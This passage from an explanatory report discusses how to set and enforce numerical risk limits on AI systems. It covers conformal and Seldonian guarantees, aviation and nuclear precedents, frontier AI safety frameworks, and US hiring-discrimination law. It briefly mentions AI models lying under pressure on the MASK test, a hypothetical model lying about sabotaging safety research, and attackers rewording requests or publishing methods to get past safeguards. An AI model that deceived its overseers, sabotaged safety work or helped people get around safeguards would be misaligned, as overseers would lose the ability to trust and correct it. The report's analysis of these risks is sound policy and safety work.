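Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a different guarantee for systems that replace an older, safer version. Their work extends conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to decide how cautious a system must be. A policy, in their terms, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. They start with an old policy whose risk is acceptable and a new one that promises better results but has not been tested. They then mix the two by limiting how much more often the system may take an action than the old policy did:

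mixed policy ∝ min(new policy, β × old policy)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that for a certain kind of message, an old version of the hospital's assistant says "can wait" 10% of the time and a new version 80%. The number β (beta) determines where the mixed version falls between them:

| β | Mixed version says "can wait" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
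| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 80% |

The method starts with a low β and raises it gradually. At each step, it estimates the mixed version's risk from the old version's records. For example, if the mixed version would take an action three times as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts three times as much. It stops raising β before the estimated risk, including an allowance for the next unseen case, exceeds the user's limit α (alpha).

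The user can change α later without retraining either version. But the guarantee concerns the average risk over all the sets of records that the hospital might have happened to collect. A Seldonian algorithm instead limits the chance that the returned model is over the limit. Neither guarantee implies the other, as two invented cases with a limit of 2% show:

| Possible results of training | Average miss rate | Chance of exceeding 2% | Which guarantee holds? |
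|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of an assistant that misses 1%, 10% chance of one that misses 11% | 2% | 10% | Only the average |
| 95% chance of an assistant that misses 2%, 5% chance of one that misses 50% | 4.4% | 5% | Only the Seldonian one, with δ at 5% |

Prinster and colleagues call an average "the natural guarantee for deployment decisions", which concern a whole population. They add that stronger guarantees need more assumptions or more cautious bounds. In their test on medical questions, a program removed doubtful claims from an AI model's answers. Their method for averages and a method with a high-probability guarantee both kept the share of false claims at or below the target, but the second method removed more true claims.

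A guarantee about the average suits a regulator who oversees hundreds of hospitals, because good and bad results partly cancel out across them. But a single hospital trains only one assistant, and its patients don't benefit from the better assistants that other data might have produced. Those patients have reason to prefer the Seldonian guarantee, perhaps with a second, looser limit to rule out disasters.

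The average guarantee also has some slack, which matters most for strict limits. The proven maximum is

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss (1 for a miss) and ε (epsilon) measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one record is swapped for another. If swapping a record changes β by 5% on average, a limit of 2% becomes a guarantee of only 6.9%. To guarantee 3%, the hospital would need enough records to bring ε down to about 1%. The proof also assumes exact weights for the records, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used estimates.

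The method nevertheless met its targets in those experiments, which used much looser limits than the hospital's. In one, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of protein design. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules of the task. Setting limits somewhat above 60% reduced the violations and slightly improved the designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

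### Changed conditions and repeated attempts

Both kinds of guarantee depend on future cases resembling the data. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of urgent messages about a new respiratory illness and 1% of all others. If the illness accounts for 5% of urgent messages during training, the overall miss rate is 1.45%, within the limit. If an outbreak raises that share to 30%, the miss rate becomes 3.7%, although the assistant has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues warn that chatbot users may also reword harmful requests to get around the training.

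Researchers have relaxed this assumption in some cases. UMass lists later work on Seldonian algorithms that stay fair when a developer trains them in one city and uses them in another with different demographics, and on algorithms that tolerate corrupted training data. These methods protect against the kinds of change their designers anticipated, so the hospital would have to describe the outbreak in advance to benefit.

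Retraining weakens the guarantee too. Thomas and colleagues calculate that if a developer runs the algorithm k times, the chance that at least one model breaks the limit can be as high as k × δ. With δ at 5% and monthly retraining, that is up to 60% in a year. The vendor could divide the 5% among the twelve runs, but this raises the smallest possible test from 149 urgent messages to 272. Using new messages for each of the twelve tests would take about 3,260 of the hospital's 4,000 urgent messages a year.

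Reusing the same test messages saves labeling, and the k × δ limit still holds if the vendor learns only whether each attempt passed and stops at the first pass. But if the vendor can see which messages the assistant missed, it can train the next version to get exactly those right, and the limit may no longer hold. The clause's requirement to draw new messages for each attempt therefore matters even when the training algorithm has its own safety test.

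## Setting limits for rare catastrophic harm

The hospital can test its limit because patients send thousands of urgent messages a year and the assistant misses enough of them to count. People also fear harms such as an AI model helping someone release a deadly virus, and nobody wants to wait for enough of these to happen to estimate their rate. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set numerical limits on rare disasters for decades, whereas AI companies have mostly described in words the risks they accept.

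### Where the aviation and nuclear limits come from

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a disaster, and they divided the one-per-ten-million rate equally among them.

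The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each possible failure, and together they may cause a disaster 100 times as often. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit has to be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. An AI company that borrowed the aviation figure would have to say which failures the figure covers and what unit replaces the flight hour.

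The UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This middle zone lets people agree on which risks are intolerable even if they disagree about what is safe enough, though critics find it vague.

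British officials compared these risks with risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. At the time, road accidents killed roughly 1 in 10,000 people in Britain each year. The comparison is imperfect, because drivers choose their risk and benefit from driving, while a reactor's neighbors may have had no choice.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consulted the public about its safety goals and compared nuclear power with coal. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents may add at most 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, reactor accidents may add at most 5 in 10 million a year.

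Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that many allow each person a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. That limit would be a poor choice for AI because a widely available model could endanger everyone, while a nuclear plant endangers mainly the people around it. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit would permit an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

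Under an individual limit, one death a year also counts the same as 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, but these can differ by a factor of 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, a yearly chance of 1 in a million is acceptable under a UK limit on transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires 1 in 100 billion. Some of the gap may reflect how much activity each limit covers, but a company looking for a precedent could still choose either figure.

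Few regulators have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did so by using airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit to society per death, then applying the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a worse measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model made it.

### Showing compliance without seeing a disaster

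Test flights can't confirm a rate of one in a billion, so engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the smaller failures that would have to occur together. They then measure how often those smaller failures happen.

Suppose an aircraft can fly as long as one of its three control computers works, and each computer fails once in 1,000 hours. A few thousand hours of testing can confirm that rate. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three computers fail in the same hour is

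1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion.

But suppose one failure in 1,000 has a cause that stops all three computers at once, such as a bug in software they share. The computers would then fail together about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit. Engineers have no reliable way to measure how often such bugs occur, so aviation authorities require stricter software development and checking when a failure would have worse consequences, rather than relying on a failure rate for software.

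The fictional hospital could use the same reasoning if it added a second check, such as a simple program that scans the messages marked "can wait" for signs of an emergency. The assistant misses 2% of the 4,000 urgent messages a year, or 80. Suppose the program overlooks 10% of urgent messages. If its errors are independent of the assistant's, it overlooks 8 of those 80. But both may miss vague messages. If the program overlooks half of the messages that the assistant misses, 40 a year get through. The hospital can find out which figure is right by testing the two together.

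AI companies also combine safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail is justified only if requests that get past the first safeguard are no more likely than others to get past the second. That may not hold for attackers, who will look for wording that defeats both.

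### Limits on computing power, capability and harm

Instead of limiting the chance of a disaster, a regulator or company can limit something easier to measure that tends to accompany it. Koessler and colleagues compare three options:

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it refers to | The amount of computation used to train a model | What the model is able to do | The likelihood and severity of harm |
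| Example | More than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's line for extra duties | The model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon | The model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000 |
| How to check it | Count the operations | Test the model | Estimate, using expert judgment and what data exist |
| Best use at present | Choosing which models to examine | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards | Helping to set capability thresholds |

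A model's capabilities only partly predict the harm it will cause, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society can defend itself. Two companies could set capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons that sound equally strict, yet accept very different risks from each. A risk threshold expresses both dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. If they set the threshold before estimating the risk, they can't decide afterward that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

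The strongest objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and while companies know how people use their models, governments know more about would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first choose a tolerable risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to judge whether plants need new safety measures. Until estimates improve, crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking a release.

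A company under pressure to meet a risk threshold may also produce an estimate that is too low. One remedy is to break an attack into stages and ask a different assessor about each, so that no single assessor controls the total. This makes manipulation harder but doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate. If five assessors each underestimate one stage by a factor of two, the final estimate is 32 times too low.

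Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators can specify which harms count, as courts do when they decide how far a person's responsibility extends. They are replying to others who argue that AI resembles electricity, whose producers cannot foresee or answer for every use. Limits on AI companies make most sense where a single event could do great harm and the company supplies the user directly.

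Choosing a risk threshold also means putting a value on lives, including those of future generations, and people will disagree. But a company that releases a model without a threshold has still accepted some level of risk, and outsiders can't see what it is. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold.

### What xAI's two numbers limited

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is unusual in having published numerical limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

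- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test that asks a model a question neutrally, then puts pressure on it to lie, and compares the answers.

The first number limits how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but the framework didn't connect it to any amount of harm. It also left out a confidence level and the number of questions. The limit would offer little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have better than even odds of getting a forbidden answer.

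The result also depends heavily on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated the rules on at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when testers tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate was 30%. The framework uses neither test, but with a limit of 1 in 20, the model would pass the chat test and fail AgentHarm.

The second number is less directly related to catastrophe. A model could pass while lying in 49% of the test's cases, and even a model that lied in 1% of them might be dangerous if those included lies about sabotaging its developer's safety research. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. xAI intended the number to limit the risk of losing control of a model, which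 dishonesty could increase, but the framework gave no reason for setting the limit at half.

xAI also did not apply the limits strictly. When it released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the framework contained no exception for coding models. xAI did not say whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit.

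xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which took effect in December, still included both numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, omits them. It adds large-scale manipulation to the dangers covered and commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each. It says xAI will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", based on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The old limits were weak, but an outsider with access to the tests could have checked whether xAI met them.

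### Companies that describe risk in words

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is organized around capability thresholds. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely, but it gives no figure for "significantly".

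The policy does set a numerical threshold for another danger, the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. These numbers help show when a capability has arrived, but they don't limit the harm it may do.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research center GovAI considers honesty about this better than commitments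 a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The policy also requires regular risk reports. Anthropic introduced them on its website as documents that "quantify risk", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives its conclusions in words:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
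| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Ratings like these are hard to check. METR, an organization that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the second rating. If Anthropic had written "below 1 in 10,000 a year", readers could tell how much METR and Anthropic disagreed.

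In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The August report does break the risk into factors to be multiplied. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, lists the ratings for kinds of misbehavior already seen as "high", "low" and "low". If "high" is close to certain and "low" means 1 in 10, the product is about 1 in 100. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, it is about 1 in a million. Both readings fit the words, so no one can tell from these ratings whether the total risk is tolerable.

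Capability thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. Koessler and colleagues preferred them in 2024 because capability tests were much more certain than risk estimates. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. Axios reports that by August, the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Estimating risk hasn't become easier either, since it depends on knowing what a model can do. Companies therefore need better evidence about their safeguards, which testers can still measure by attacking them.

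METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 2025 policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum probability for it. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy used "critical capability levels" and also set no maximum probability of harm.

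*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

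The scores involve subjective judgment and measure what companies wrote, not how safely they act. They also predate the 2026 policies from Anthropic and xAI. Still, a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the science doesn't fully explain the shortage of measurable limits.

The public has little say in these decisions. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. xAI's 2026 framework mentions surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information about a model's effects. Neither company commits to asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

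### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk in measurable terms, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards fall short. If a risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it.

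The code leaves each company to choose and justify its own risk tiers, so it sets no maximum probability of harm. The code influenced xAI's 2026 framework, which cites it and refers to risk tiers and safety margins but doesn't define the boundaries between tiers.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. As xAI quotes it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

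SB 53 sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A company that accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one that accepted 1 in a million could both publish compliant frameworks. Each company chooses its own wording but can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies a reason to avoid numbers. Prosecutors could easily show that a model answered 1 in 10 restricted questions when its maker had promised fewer than 1 in 20, but would struggle to prove that a risk was not "acceptable".

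### From a tolerated harm to a testable failure rate

A regulator could make a limit on catastrophic harm testable by working backward from it to a maximum failure rate for a safeguard. The following example uses invented figures for a safeguard meant to stop an AI model from helping with biological attacks.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people and would not have succeeded without the model | 1 in 10,000 | Value judgment |
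| People who seriously seek the model's help with such an attack each year | 10 | Estimate from intelligence and usage data |
| Chance that the model's help turns a person's failure into success | 1% | Expert estimate |
| Expected attacks per year without a safeguard | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | Calculation |
| Share of these people who may get past the safeguard | 0.0001 / 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 | Calculation |
| Attempts each person makes before giving up or losing access | 100 | Estimate from usage data |
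| Highest failure rate per attempt | About 1 in 100,000 | Calculation that assumes independent attempts |

The first row counts only attacks that the model makes possible, because the company can't be responsible for those that would have succeeded anyway. It also gives an absolute figure rather than a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

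To show that the last figure holds at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts, none of which got through. Software can generate that many, but if they were slightly altered copies of a few requests, the tester would learn little about what real attackers would try. If the test counted people instead of attempts, it would need about 3,000 skilled testers, none of whom got through.

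By comparison, a safeguard that let 1 in 20 of these people through would allow one attack every 200 years on average, 50 times the tolerated rate. If it instead failed on 1 in 20 independent attempts, more than 99% of people who made 100 attempts would get through. xAI's limit applied to a fixed list of questions, so it could have meant either of these rates or neither.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the table. If one person publishes a method of getting past the safeguard, everyone else can use it. Suppose the only way past the safeguard is a published method, and the ten people's attempts are spread evenly over the year. To stay within 1 in 1,000, the company could leave a working method available for just under nine hours a year in total. A regulator could check this by recording when each method appears and how long the company takes to block it.

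The calculation also assumes that the safeguard is on. If 1% of the people in the table reached a version of the model without it, that alone would be ten times the permitted share. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors may be less likely than the public to plan an attack, but a test of the filter itself would not have revealed that it wasn't running. A regulator would need a separate limit on the share of conversations that bypass the safeguard.

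The estimates in the second and third rows matter even more. If there were 100 would-be attackers instead of 10, and the model's help gave each a 10% chance instead of 1%, the safeguard could let only 1 in 100,000 people past. If there were one attacker with a 0.1% chance, it could let 1 in 10 past. If both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the limit could be one that companies would easily meet or one that nobody could test, depending on the direction of the error.

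The public's total risk also depends on the number of companies. If five companies each used up a yearly tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. A regulator would have to set the total first and then divide it among the companies, as aviation regulators divided theirs among the 100 possible failures.

Members of the public can help choose the tolerated risk in the first row, through surveys or panels like those for the hospital. They don't need to estimate how many attackers there are, and the company shouldn't make that estimate alone, because a low estimate would loosen its own limit. If the regulator publishes the whole table, except details that would help attackers, anyone who doubts a figure can replace it and see how strict the safeguard would have to be.

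## Giving the limit legal force

A regulator who has worked out how often a safeguard may fail still needs a way to make companies comply with that limit. The fictional hospital's clause likewise binds nobody until the vendor signs it or a law requires it.

### Six routes

| Route | Who may set the number | Who tests | Who sees the data | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legislature, or an agency it has authorized | The company, an auditor or the agency | The agency, and the public if the rule requires publication | A fine or an order to stop |
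| Product approval | The approving agency | Usually the company, under the agency's rules | The agency; the public may get a summary | The company can't sell the product, or faces a stricter procedure |
| Procurement contract | The buyer and the vendor | Whoever the contract names | The two parties, unless the contract says otherwise | Lost payment, damages or the end of the contract |
| License condition | The authority that licenses the hospital, bank or other user | The license holder or an inspector | The authority | A suspended or lost license |
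| Court settlement | The two sides, often with a judge's approval | Often an independent reviewer | The two sides, the reviewer and the court | A court order and penalties for ignoring it |
| Liability standard | A court, after someone is hurt, unless a law has fixed the standard | Experts for each side | The two sides, through the lawsuit | Compensation for the injured person |

Product approval has the most direct penalty. A glucose monitor that misses its limits stays in the stricter device class, so the FDA doesn't have to sue its maker. A regulation can cover every vendor at once, but only if the agency has the power to issue it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin, but it may issue binding rules under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. It therefore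 can't set a compulsory pass mark for hiring software.

A settlement can require more than the law behind it. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a claim that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated in delivering housing ads, and the two sides later agreed on numerical limits. By the end of 2023, the difference in sex makeup between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did see it had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads. For estimated race or ethnicity, the difference had to be within the same limit for 81.0% of the ads. An outside company checked the results, and a federal court supervised the settlement until June 2026. The limits probably mattered more to Meta than the fine, which was only about $115,000.

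An existing limit on an AI system's failure rate can help either side in a liability case. Levy and Perl suggest that courts could come to treat a certified failure rate as a benchmark, as they treat accepted risk standards in aviation and medicine. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. If the law required a 2% limit on missed emergencies, a patient whose emergency the assistant missed could use this presumption by showing that the assistant broke the limit. One missed emergency wouldn't prove that, since even an assistant within the limit misses some. The patient would need the test data, which the hospital and the vendor hold.

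### What a group without regulatory power can do

A patients' association can ask officials to issue a regulation, approve a product or attach conditions to a license, but it can't do these things itself. Anyone may petition a US federal agency for a new rule or comment on a proposed one, and the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. In both cases, officials decide what happens next.

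A group with a legal claim gains more leverage by suing. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued Facebook in 2018, four years before the Justice Department's settlement. Their own settlement stopped advertisers from targeting housing ads by age, sex or postal code, but it set no numerical limit on who saw the ads.

The procurement contract is usually the best place to start. The association doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, and the hospital can agree to a number that no legislature has considered. Its weakness is that courts generally let only the parties enforce a contract, unless the contract gives that right to someone else. The hospital's patients could therefore ask for four more lines in the clause:

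> 10. The patients' association and the hospital choose the tester together. The vendor pays for the test but has no say in the choice.
> 11. The tester publishes the number of messages tested, the number of errors and the confidence bound for every limit.
> 12. If the vendor withholds information the tester needs, the assistant fails.
> 13. The patients' association may enforce this clause in court.

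Line 13 is the one the hospital's lawyers are most likely to resist. Without it, a hospital that has come to depend on the assistant could agree with the vendor to ignore a failed test, and the patients could do nothing about it.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known number in US discrimination law is weaker than it looks. Suppose a hiring program selects 12% of the men who apply and 9% of the women. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

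9% / 12% = 0.75.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests that cover this case. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024), meaning that a procedure substantially disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

That evidence doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law. Under the guidelines, an employer with a low ratio should show that its procedure is a valid way to choose workers. In court, the applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the ratio is relevant only to this step. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

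EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines calls four-fifths a "rule of thumb" that keeps enforcement agencies focused on serious gaps. It also says the rule does not permit discrimination of up to 20%, because other evidence can prove discrimination at any ratio.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares selections or rejections. In one of the EEOC's examples, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a comfortable ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio, because the figures came from a large national sample and the difference was big enough to matter in practice.

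The guidelines' rule on missing data is worth copying. If an employer has no data on a procedure's impact and employs fewer people from some group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer that the procedure has an adverse impact. An employer therefore can't rely on keeping no records to avoid trouble. Line 12 of the hospital's clause uses the same idea.

### Small samples and significance tests

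The four-fifths rule compares observed rates and makes no allowance for chance. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black selection rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The agencies say they would not act on such numbers alone, but would if the pattern continued over time.

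Larger employers have the same problem. Suppose a program gives every applicant the same 12% chance of selection, and 100 men and 100 women apply. By luck alone, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 55% of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, this happens about 7% of the time. The rule also misses real gaps. If the program's true selection rates are 12% for men and 9% for women, and 100 of each apply, the women's observed rate will be at least four-fifths of the men's about 45% of the time.

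A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups had equal prospects. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. The two methods can disagree in either direction:

| Applicants in each group | Men and women selected | Ratio | How often chance would produce such a gap | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
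|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% and 9% | 0.75 | About 56% | Flags it | Doesn't |
| 1,000 | 12% and 9% | 0.75 | About 3% | Flags it | Flags it |
| 10,000 | 12% and 11% | 0.92 | About 3% | Doesn't | Flags it |

The agencies chose the ratio as their main tool because significance tests often miss even large, real differences when an employer hires few people. But the guidelines allow exceptions for the first and last rows. A large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, while a small one may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The guidelines leave the agencies and courts to decide whether one percentage point matters in practice, which is a value judgment.

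Neither method makes the employer prove that its program is fair. A limit like the hospital's would do so by requiring the lower 95% confidence bound on the ratio to be above 0.8. At a selection rate of 12%, an employer would need about 800 applicants in each group to pass, even if it selected the same share of both. Such a rule would suit a vendor that pools data from many employers, but few small firms could meet it.

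### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The legal theory behind the ratio is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain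 "inherent biases". In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

The strongest attack on the 1978 guidelines came on June 9, 2026, from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race to keep their selection rates within the guidelines' limit. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it.

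The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow disparate-impact claims, but only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer would win. Under these standards, a claim based on a ratio of 0.75 from a plausible hiring program would rarely succeed.

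The opinion is partly right about incentives. An employer that watches one ratio can raise it by choosing hires to hit a target instead of fixing a bad test. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to ban the crudest way of doing this, which is to set different cutoff scores for different races or sexes. The argument is weaker against a limit on errors, such as a maximum share of qualified applicants in each group that a program may wrongly reject. An employer can meet that limit by making the program more accurate for everyone.

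The opinion doesn't change the statute. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes an employment lawyer who says private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and Crowell & Moring notes that the opinion lacks the force of law. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. But federal agencies are acting on it. The government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal of its guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though the agency had not issued the rule when the article appeared.

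A job applicant can therefore still use the ratio as evidence in a private lawsuit, but can't expect the federal government to pursue the case. This makes state law more important, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some states may still require employers to collect the data.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City took the ratio from the federal guidelines but left out the threshold. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish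 a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to the results. The audits are more thorough than the federal guidelines in one respect, since they also compare combinations of sex and race, which the EEOC told employers they did not have to do. A tool that treats men and women equally overall, and black and white applicants equally overall, could still disadvantage black women.

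Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

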